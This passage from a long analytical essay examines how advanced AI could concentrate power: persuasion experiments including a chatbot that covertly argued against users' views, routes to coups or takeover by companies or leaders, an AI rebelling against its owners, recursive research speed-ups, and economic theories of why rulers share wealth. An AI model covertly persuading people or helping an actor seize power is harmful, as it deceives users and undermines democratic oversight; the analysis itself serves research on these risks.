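Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

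AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. Persuasive AI gives its supplier power even if everyone can use it, because the supplier can decide which positions it will argue for.

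In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

These participants had also agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to change their minds, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage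 point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up, and most people probably do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who ask AI for advice on the question at issue, as the president and citizens do in the merger story. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment closer to that case, in which 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with the help of a biased AI assistant. Their views moved towards the assistant's, and warnings about the bias did not help.

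More specific warnings may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot was less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested when people learned that it was trying to persuade them and what its instructions were. A simpler label had little effect. However, someone running a covert campaign would not disclose the chatbot's instructions.

Elections so far show little sign of mass persuasion by AI. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at one Democratic firm says the firm sent more than 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. Political advertisers spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated ads before the November midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*.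 Most of the sponsors were Republicans, but the Democrats won in a landslide. One election cannot show what would have happened without the ads, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked more widely and also found no evidence that success in experiments carries over to real life. Persuading millions of voters by chatbot therefore looks like a weak route to power at present. Shaping the advice a few hundred officials ask AI for seems more dangerous, and none of these experiments tested it.

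### Why an attempt might fail

People who are powerful now would fight to stay powerful. A government can tax, regulate or raid a company long before the company has an army, and nonplus gives this as the main reason for rating the company-only routes so low. The objection is much weaker for a head of government, who already commands the police and the tax office that would stop a company. Resistance also depends on other powerful people noticing in time, which they may fail to do if they rely on the same AI-written briefings as everyone else.

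Armies change slowly, too, and today's drones still need crews to launch them. Steckler points out in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons as a company commander, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid.

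Steckler considers an AI that rebels against its owners, which would have to take weapons from people who object. A head of state could order the same weapons through the normal budget, and might need only enough to match a few battalions. Competition between countries may also speed up rearmament with AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects countries to depend on AI for defence because their enemies will use it to attack, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Still, if rearmament takes ten or twenty years, legislators have time to set rules for it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

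Would-be rulers may also hesitate to rely on AI. Dictators have long had to choose between able subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains how AI seems to solve this problem by watching officials more closely or replacing them. Software could report changes in a governor's spending or meetings, so the ruler wouldn't have to rely on an informant with his own interests. Gunitsky doubts this will work. Even if AI reliably obeys its operators, a dictator who cannot read code has to trust the engineers who decide who the operator is. A ruler who replaces ten thousand officials with AI may therefore come to fear fifty engineers. This would give the ruler's rivals some protection but the public little, since the engineers can bargain for themselves.

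### Signs that a route is opening

The clearest warning sign of a military coup would be armed machines that can operate inside the country without anyone who could refuse an order. Other signs would be training rules that put a leader's commands above the law and an army that buys all its AI from one supplier. Mukunda describes a continuing fight between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. If governments can punish suppliers for setting such limits, the limits probably won't last. A sign of exclusive access would be a growing gap between the AI that a few insiders can use and the AI that courts, legislators and outside inspectors can use.

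The slower routes would leave traces in public accounts and procedures. AI companies might come to supply most of a government's revenue, or stop funding rival candidates and unite behind one. Police might acquire surveillance systems that no review board has the power to switch off. Signs of control over information would include ministries, newsrooms and voters all taking advice from the same supplier, or a repeat of the eight-week experiment finding that covert persuasion moves opinion by ten points instead of one. Courts would be falling behind if they regularly ruled government uses of AI illegal only after the government had dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

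## Judging whether one actor or several will lead

Five measures help in judging whether insiders with exclusive access to AI could pull far ahead of everyone else: the gap between the leading developers, the gap between their models and the best ones anyone can download, who holds the chips and data centres, how strong companies' unreleased models are, and how much AI research is done by AI. In late 2026, published test scores suggest several leaders, but the distribution of chips and the progress inside companies make a single leader more plausible than the scores alone would suggest.

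### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American AI companies are nearly level. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on it in early November, five more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI says the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. OpenAI closed the gap in about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied Fable 5.2. A lead on published scores therefore depends partly on which company released a model most recently.

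First place also changes hands often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a second index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in late October (Zvi, *AI #192*). Fable 5.2 overtook it about two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Zvi's *AI #195* puts GPT-6.2 Astra three points behind. Other companies are not far behind. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared models working inside coding tools in July, OpenAI's best scored 80, Anthropic's 77, Elon Musk's Grok 76 and Meta's 69.

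Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking up when a closed model had first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

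Many people who can download a strong model cannot run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top, compared with three points below for the best open model of any size.

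Computing power is much less evenly spread than test scores. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, by Epoch AI's count. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to its data on chip owners. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. For 2031 it projects 15 per cent for China, about 5 per cent for Europe and about 11 per cent for other countries, which leaves nearly 70 per cent for the United States.

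This advantage in computing power has produced a smaller lead than one might expect. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of about seven months in models. Control of chips also has limits. The Chinese company Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

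Public rankings leave out unreleased models. In August, Anthropic described one, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. By late November, unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which draws on Axios' interviews with more than two dozen people. One of these models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Including them makes the lag of open-weight models longer than Raschka's 93 days, as he acknowledges. They need not widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies have them, but outsiders cannot check.

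AI is also doing more of the research behind new AI models. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted.

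Most of the acceleration from automating research would come with the last few tasks. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would take 74 per cent of the old time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A developer that automated the last few tasks a few months before its rivals could therefore pull ahead after years of being nearly level with them.

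### How a small lead could become decisive

A simple model shows when research that feeds on itself would speed up. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and R for all the research done so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

r measures how strongly research increases A. When AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

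Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r equal to 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. With r equal to 0.5, those three take one year, two years and four years. Nobody knows the true value of r for research done entirely by AI.

A rival three months behind on the same path stays three months behind whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the gap in software quality changes. If software takes six months to double in quality, the leader's is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's. If it takes one month, the leader's is eight times as good, even without further acceleration. If it takes two years, the leader's advantage is only 9 per cent. A lead becomes decisive if it grows large enough for the leader to stop the others from catching up, for example by disabling their data centres.

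Anthropic describes three futures for AI-led research. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, people still choose the direction but AI does most of the work, and a company of 100 people could match an organisation of 100,000. In the third and most extreme, AI systems design their own successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports the company's caution that even these systems could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections before a constitution allows.

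In the most extreme case, only computing power would limit the pace of AI progress, according to The Decoder. Whoever had the most chips would then have the advantage, and that may not be the developer with the best model. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier developers, so a cloud company or a government could redirect much of it to a developer that is behind, or to the leader.

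Diminishing returns and leaked secrets could both stop a lead from growing. Returns to research may diminish (r below 1) as the easy discoveries run out and the remaining ones need larger experiments. Secrets also leak when researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them, or when security fails. Zvi reported that friendly hackers testing Anthropic's security got into its internal chat system through a weakness in another company's software.

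Rivals can also copy a model they can query by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. In July the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translated Chinese blog post by FuneralAI, observes that many Chinese models with scores close to Fable 5's appeared only after Anthropic had released it. Copying may explain part of that, but so may the ease of following a method that someone else has shown to work. A company that keeps its best model internal, even for good safety reasons, gives rivals no answers to train on, so its lead could grow fastest when outsiders can see the least of it.

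Relying on the same suppliers slows all AI developers. Only three companies make the advanced memory that AI chips need, and the chairman of one maker's parent group expects demand to exceed supply by about 20 per cent through 2030, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Even a developer whose software becomes eight times as good has to wait for memory along with its rivals, unless it can outbid them or a government gives it priority.

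### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country would need factories, power stations and weapons, as well as better AI, to become stronger than all the others together. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that one country could reach that position by growing faster than the rest, without conquering anyone.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, so that it produces a third as much as everyone else combined. If it grows by 30 per cent a year and the others by 3, the ratio after t years is

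1/3 × (1.30/1.03)^t

The country passes half of world output after 4.7 years, when the ratio reaches 1. It passes 90 per cent after 14 years and 99 per cent after about 24.5 years. The other countries' output has roughly doubled over that time, but they have become almost irrelevant as buyers, lenders or military rivals.

The result depends heavily on how long the others stay at 3 per cent. If they too began to grow by 30 per cent a year after some delay, the shares would stop changing from then on:

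| Delay before the others match the leader's growth | Leader's lasting share of world output |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |
| 20 years | 97% |

A lead of a few months, like today's, would hardly change the leader's share. Davidson's argument is more robust if growth keeps accelerating, for the same reason as in research. Being a year behind makes a country's economy 3 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be when growth is 3 per cent a year, but half the size when output doubles every year. As growth accelerates, the follower could therefore fall further behind in output even while copying everything the leader does.

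Growth of 30 per cent a year is a bold assumption. China averaged about 10 per cent in its fastest decades, and Furman estimates that the AI boom has so far added a total of 0.6 per cent to American output. After 25 years at 30 per cent, an economy would be about 700 times its original size, and it would have to find enough land, energy and ores within its borders or buy them abroad. Foreign sellers of scarce materials would then share in the growth. Output is also an imperfect measure of power. A state with 1 per cent of world output and a few hundred nuclear warheads could still deter an invasion, unless the leading actor found a way to disarm it.

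### Whether AI tends towards a single supplier

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could. Water is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under every street would be expensive and wouldn't supply any more water. AI is similar in one respect, since training a model has a large one-time cost that the developer can spread over any number of customers. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (November 2025).

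The market's record mostly supports those who expect several actors to lead. A frontier model can lose first place within weeks, and its owner must then pay for another, whereas water pipes last for decades. Customers can also change supplier far more easily than a household can change its water company. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that in September they could get an open model two points behind Fable 5 for 30 per cent of the price. Catching up has also become easier. On SemiAnalysis's combined scale, where 100 marks the best result of the period on each test, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

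Closed models still earn most of the money, however. They took 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. Interconnects attributes this to the best closed models continually making new and more valuable tasks possible, so that open models are always catching up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also says closed developers could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from users. The company with the most users would get the most feedback, improve fastest and attract still more users. If that effect proved strong, AI could become a monopoly even though training costs had not made it one.

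The evidence so far fits a market with a handful of large suppliers, but it concerns only what companies sell. A developer whose AI could do its own research might gain more from using its best model than from renting it out, and competition for customers would then do little to restrain it.

### Several companies under one government

Even without a merger, four rival companies would form a single pole if one government could command them all. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, as Zvi describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Later that month the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer". Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a de facto licensing regime and welcomes it because of the models' hacking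 abilities. OpenAI received clearance in July. Blocking a release is a lesser power than deciding what a company does with its model, but a government that could do both would have that kind of command.

Independent states are harder to combine, because no higher authority can order them to merge. Few states are at the frontier of AI, but two are enough for a multipolar world. The United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's analysis of Epoch AI's data.

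In the hypothetical country of ten million, a second domestic AI company would weaken the five owners, but it would not protect citizens from a prime minister who controlled both companies. A foreign model that the prime minister could not switch off might protect them.

### What middle powers can buy

Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea have considerable economic and military power but do not lead in AI. One argument is that they can keep that power without building frontier models if they can buy access to them, much as most countries grew rich using computers they had not invented. In the growth example, if bought-in AI raised growth outside the leading country from 3 to 20 per cent a year, the leader would need about 14 years instead of 5 to pass half of world output, and about 71 instead of 25 to reach 99 per cent.

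But the seller has to keep selling, and a government that approves customers one by one can refuse foreign ones. Zvi reported in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests frontier models. Customers also can't buy a model that its developer keeps internal. And if AI adds €100 billion to a country's output but the supplier charges €90 billion for it, the country gains little, so middle powers have a strong interest in competition between suppliers.

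Open-weight models give countries some protection against being cut off, because nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. A country with enough chips would then fall only some months behind, which is tolerable while progress is steady but dangerous if doublings start to take weeks. Europe's projected 5 per cent share of computing power would limit how widely it could use such models.

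Some middle powers also control supplies that the leading country needs. South Korea is home to SK Hynix, one of the three makers of advanced memory chips, and could respond to a cut-off by withholding those chips. That leverage would last until the leading country had built enough memory factories of its own, which normally takes years but might take less time with AI good enough to run the construction.

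## Asking why those in power would keep sharing

Whichever company or country leads in AI, people without work would depend on those in power to keep paying them long after the original promise. Social scientists have three main explanations for why rulers share: they fear revolt, they profit from productive subjects, or they need supporters. All three assume that rulers are selfish, which may be unfair to some, but a promise meant to last for generations has to hold under selfish rulers too.

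### Concessions to prevent a revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, describe a country in which a rich elite governs and a poor majority can revolt. The rich would lose everything in a revolt, so they make concessions when the poor would gain from one. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simple form of the condition. Let θ be the share of income that goes to the rich, and µ the share of output that a revolt would destroy for good. Without a revolt or a transfer, the poor receive 1 − θ of output. After a revolt they divide everything that is left, 1 − µ. They gain from revolting if

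θ > µ

Suppose the rich receive 80 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy half the economy. A revolt would still raise the income of the poor from 20 to 50 per cent of the old output. The rich could offer a transfer that raises it to 60 per cent, but the transfer might not last. The poor can organise a revolt only at certain moments, such as a deep recession, and afterwards the rich have no reason to keep paying. If such moments come one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, the offer is worth only as much to the poor as a steady 28 per cent, so they would still revolt.

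Extending the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set the tax every year and keep its 60 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson think Western European elites extended the vote largely because it committed them to future sharing, which a one-off payment could not do. The commitment can fail, as it did in Argentina, which introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912 but had its democracy ended by coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

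The rich can also repress the poor. They bear the cost of repression only in years when the poor threaten to revolt, but if they give the poor the vote, they face higher taxes every year. An elite that can repress cheaply will therefore usually prefer to. Acemoglu finds that democracy emerges in the model only when inequality is moderate. When inequality is low, the poor have little to gain from a revolt. When it is very high, a democratic majority would tax the rich so heavily that they would rather pay for repression.

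AI could raise θ by moving income to owners, which gives the poor more reason to revolt and the rich more reason to repress. It could also make repression cheaper. The model assumes that every revolt succeeds, but a robot army would change that. If a revolt succeeds with probability s and failed rebels end up with nothing, it is worth attempting only if

s × (1 − µ) > 1 − θ

With the numbers above, s must be more than 40 per cent. If the rich took 95 per cent of income, a 10 per cent chance would be enough, since the poor would have little to lose. But drones that obey the government could push the chance below 10 per cent, or even below 1 per cent. The rich would then not need to offer transfers or votes.

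Countries that already have elections are better placed, though a small elite can still offset the power that voting gives citizens. In another of Acemoglu's models, the elite responds to democracy by spending more on lobbying and other informal power, and in the simplest version it spends just enough to cancel what citizens gained from the vote. Smaller elites spend more because each member keeps a larger share of the gains, so the five owners in the hypothetical country would be harder to restrain than five thousand. The result weakens if the law limits how much influence money can buy. Work by Acemoglu and three colleagues also found that democracies collect more tax but have little or no effect on inequality, so voters do not always take as much as the first model implies.

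### Rulers who live off taxes

A ruler who doesn't fear revolt may still want his subjects to be healthy and skilled. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but kept out roving bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. A bandit who stays in one place, instead of taking everything and moving on, can collect more over the years if he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by paying for anything that raises their output enough for the extra tax to exceed the cost.

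A ruler who takes 40 per cent of any extra income gets back a dollar he spends only if it adds at least $2.50 (1/0.4) to output. If his share were smaller, the dollar would have to add more.

| Output added by a dollar of schooling | Returned to the ruler at a 40% tax | Does he pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.20 | Yes |
| $2.50 | $1.00 | Breaks even |
| $1.50 | $0.60 | No |
| $1.00 | $0.40 | No |

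A dollar spent on schooling that adds $1.50 to the economy still makes the country richer, but the ruler loses 40 cents because he collects only 60 cents in return. If AI lowered the value of educated workers, he would therefore cut schools well before schooling stopped being useful. If a power station for more data centres added $3 for each dollar spent, he would collect $1.20 per dollar, as much as he does from a good school now, without having to educate anyone.

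Even with human workers, this theory explains schools and roads much better than it explains pensions. A monthly payment to people who produce nothing brings the ruler no extra tax revenue, except where it prevents unrest. Olson's rulers treat their country better if they expect to stay, since a ruler who may soon be gone has reason to confiscate whatever he can. But a ruler with AI might stay for decades and look after his data centres without gaining any reason to support people who produce nothing.

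Olson's comparison with democracy is more encouraging. Suppose an autocrat collects the most revenue at a tax rate of one third. At that rate, raising one more dollar in tax would shrink national income by $3, and his third of that loss would cancel the dollar. A majority that also earned a third of all market income would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower tax. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one earning a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing.

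If AI took away most people's earnings, they would have less reason to keep taxes low. A majority with no market income would choose the same tax rate as the autocrat but spend the money on itself. By Olson's reasoning, AI would therefore make an autocrat less willing to spend on his subjects and a democratic majority more willing to tax the owners. The majority would benefit only if it could still make the owners pay.

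### Paying the people who keep a leader in office

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) starts with the people who could remove a leader. The "winning coalition" is the smallest group whose support keeps her in office, and the "selectorate" is everyone with a say in choosing her. She can give her coalition private rewards, such as bribes and contracts, or provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as safe streets. In the paper's example, she has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A coalition of 10 would prefer private rewards, because each member would get $100. If the coalition had 100 members, each would get only $10 in private rewards, so they would prefer the public good.

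Suppose a president has a budget of $100 billion and needs the support of 10 million of her country's 20 million voters. She could give each of those supporters $10,000. A general with the same budget who needs only 1,000 officers and officials could give each of them $100 million. If spending the money on hospitals, courts and clean water instead would be worth $15,000 to every resident, the president's supporters would choose the services and the general's would choose the cash.

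The general would not even have to pay them that much. If an officer deserts him for a challenger, the challenger may replace the officer once the coup is over. In the model, the officer's chance of a place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the challenger could pick his 1,000 supporters from a million party members, that chance would be one in a thousand. The officer therefore stays loyal for much less, and the general keeps the difference.

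This theory does not directly involve labour. An elected leader who needs 10 million votes has to please 10 million people whether or not they have jobs, so mass unemployment alone would not end the sharing. AI could end it by reducing the number of people a leader needs. If drones replaced the officers and software replaced the officials, the general might need only 50 engineers and company heads, and could give each of them $2 billion.

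A universal cash payment is also less secure than clean air. Paying all 20 million voters would give them $5,000 each, while paying only the president's supporters would give them $10,000 each. The president could pay only her supporters if nothing stopped her from changing the list of recipients, whereas she cannot easily limit clean air to them.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, find the argument appealing but say that the statistical method behind its main tests suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that the tests leave out something related to both coalition size and the outcome. Large coalitions usually occur in democracies, which have other features, such as a free press, that may make leaders behave well. It is therefore unclear whether elections alone would protect the payment if a country's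 other democratic institutions decayed.

### Oil, aid and money without workers

Some governments already live on income that requires little work from their citizens. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the danger of revolution to the coalition theory. A leader facing that danger can improve people's lives so that they have less reason to rebel, or restrict the press, public meetings and communications so that they find it harder to organise. Restrictions also damage business, because traders and employers need information as much as rebels do. That damage reduces the income of a leader who relies on taxes from ordinary work, but hardly affects one who relies on oil or foreign aid. In the paper's tests, leaders with oil or aid were the best equipped to survive mass movements.

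This is one explanation for the "resource curse", the tendency of undemocratic countries with rich natural resources to do worse than similar countries without them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse". Once companies and states earn their money from AI, they argue, they will get no return on educating or employing people and will stop doing it. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out or loses customers to cleaner energy, which forces rulers to develop other industries and their workers. AI would put no such pressure on them.

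But oil states have behaved very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, trace such differences to how rulers judge the threats to their own survival. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and it suggests that rulers would have less reason to share if AI removed those threats.

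Political scientists disagree about whether oil also weakens democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments tax little and spend a lot, which dampens demands for a say in government. They can afford large security forces. And their people do not move into the industrial and service jobs where earlier generations elsewhere learned to organise. AI could have all three effects, and could do more than oil to keep people out of such jobs.

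Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also make them less democratic, such as a history of weak government, and comparing countries can make those differences look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, to see whether they became less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests pointed slightly the other way. In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that the long period hid a change. Oil made autocracies less likely to become democratic, they said, but only after governments took control of the industry from foreign companies, which had kept much of the profit before the 1970s.

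If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who collects the money, and a government that lives on taxes from a few AI companies would be more like an oil state after the 1970s than before. But their evidence is mostly about autocracies that stayed autocratic. Norway, which keeps its oil money in a public fund, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil is therefore better evidence that AI would help existing autocrats than that it would destroy an established democracy. Even the autocrats with the most oil have needed soldiers and clerks, so we can't learn from them what happens when a ruler needs neither.

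### Losing influence gradually

Citizens could lose their influence over those in power without any ruler deciding to cut them off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could function without people. As AI replaces human work and thought in each, people lose influence over all of them, and the losses reinforce one another. For example, a company might replace its staff with AI to keep up with a competitor. A ministry that now gets its revenue from such companies might then write rules to suit them, and voters might hear about those rules from AI-written news. Everyone involved may be acting reasonably, and the AI systems may all be obeying their operators.

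Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as layoffs that provoke strikes and then laws against further layoffs. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect to become unnecessary may fight while they are still needed. Jedlička therefore thinks the most serious disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

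The objection makes it less certain that power would concentrate quietly, but it doesn't establish who would win a fight over it. That depends mostly on timing, because strikes and tax protests hurt the powerful only while people do much of the work, and partial automation could raise wages during those same years. Workers may see little reason to strike while their pay is rising, and by the time it falls, a strike may no longer hurt anyone. Early protests could also lead a frightened government to buy surveillance systems it would not otherwise have bought.

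### Reasons the payments might continue anyway

Rich countries already support many people whose work they do not need. In a piece for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell and Anson Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people who are destitute, disabled or old. They explain how this could continue without workers. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes pay for the courts that pursue him. They keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. As long as everyone expects this to continue, no single person gains by cheating.

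Pensions show that people can receive money without having labour to withhold, but pensioners have other leverage. They vote, and so do their children, who would otherwise have to support them. Today's workers also expect to be old one day, so they have a personal interest in keeping pensions. The five owners in the hypothetical country would never expect to need the monthly payment. Disabled and destitute people are a better comparison, because most taxpayers don't expect to join them, but they are a minority whom a much larger working population can support. Under full automation, a very small group would be paying for almost everyone else.

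A small group of payers could also agree to stop paying more easily than millions of taxpayers could. As Olson explains, anyone who acts for a group of a million bears the full burden but gets about a millionth of the benefit, while in a small group each member's share can be worth the effort. Five owners could settle new terms in one meeting, while ten million recipients would have to organise a campaign. Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end an arrangement that rested only on their goodwill towards one another. The example of pensions is therefore best used as an argument for keeping elections, and gives little reason to expect payments to continue if elections stop mattering.

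Ordinary people might also keep some power by being able to disrupt production. Trammell and Patel argue that real power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and that technology may make more people capable of destruction even as it makes their labor unnecessary. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people once got from work and now have to get from a gym. Similarly, a society that no longer needed workers could design other ways for people to exert influence.

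The revolt condition implies that a threat of sabotage could be believable. If the rich took 99 per cent of all income, the poor would gain from a successful revolt even if it destroyed 98 per cent of the economy. But the sabotage would also have to succeed, and the same AI that guards the data centres would look for saboteurs. Weapons that one person can use are also a poor substitute for a strike, because they can be used without thousands of people agreeing that the complaint is fair. If one person in a million would release a homemade virus, a country of ten million would have ten such people. A safer kind of disruption would require many people to act together, as a strike does. Epoch AI suggests giving citizens switches that shut down machines they own, but the state would have to allow the switches and leave them connected.

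The most hopeful reply is that sharing could become very cheap. After 25 years of 30 per cent annual growth, paying everyone today's average income would take about 0.14 per cent of output if the population stayed the same. After 25 years at 3 per cent, it would take 48 per cent. Trammell and Patel add that taxing owners would in one respect do less harm than taxing workers does now, because the state would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters may also see an inherited fortune in machines as less deserved than a salary. Competition with other countries would be a weak excuse for stopping the payments, since 0.14 per cent of output would hardly help a country keep up.

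If sharing is very cheap, a weak motive could be enough, such as a little sympathy, some fear of riots or a wish to be remembered well. People are therefore more likely to receive a modest income they can survive on than any of the three theories would suggest. A weak motive is much less likely to sustain a plan that promises citizens a fixed share of AI's gains, because a tenth of output is still a tenth however large the economy becomes, and Olson notes that autocrats want expensive things besides food and palaces, above all military power, prestige and territory. Even a modest income isn't guaranteed just because it would cost little. Basic health care would have taken only a small part of Equatorial Guinea's oil money, but the president's circle kept the money.

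## Counting what middlemen take on the way

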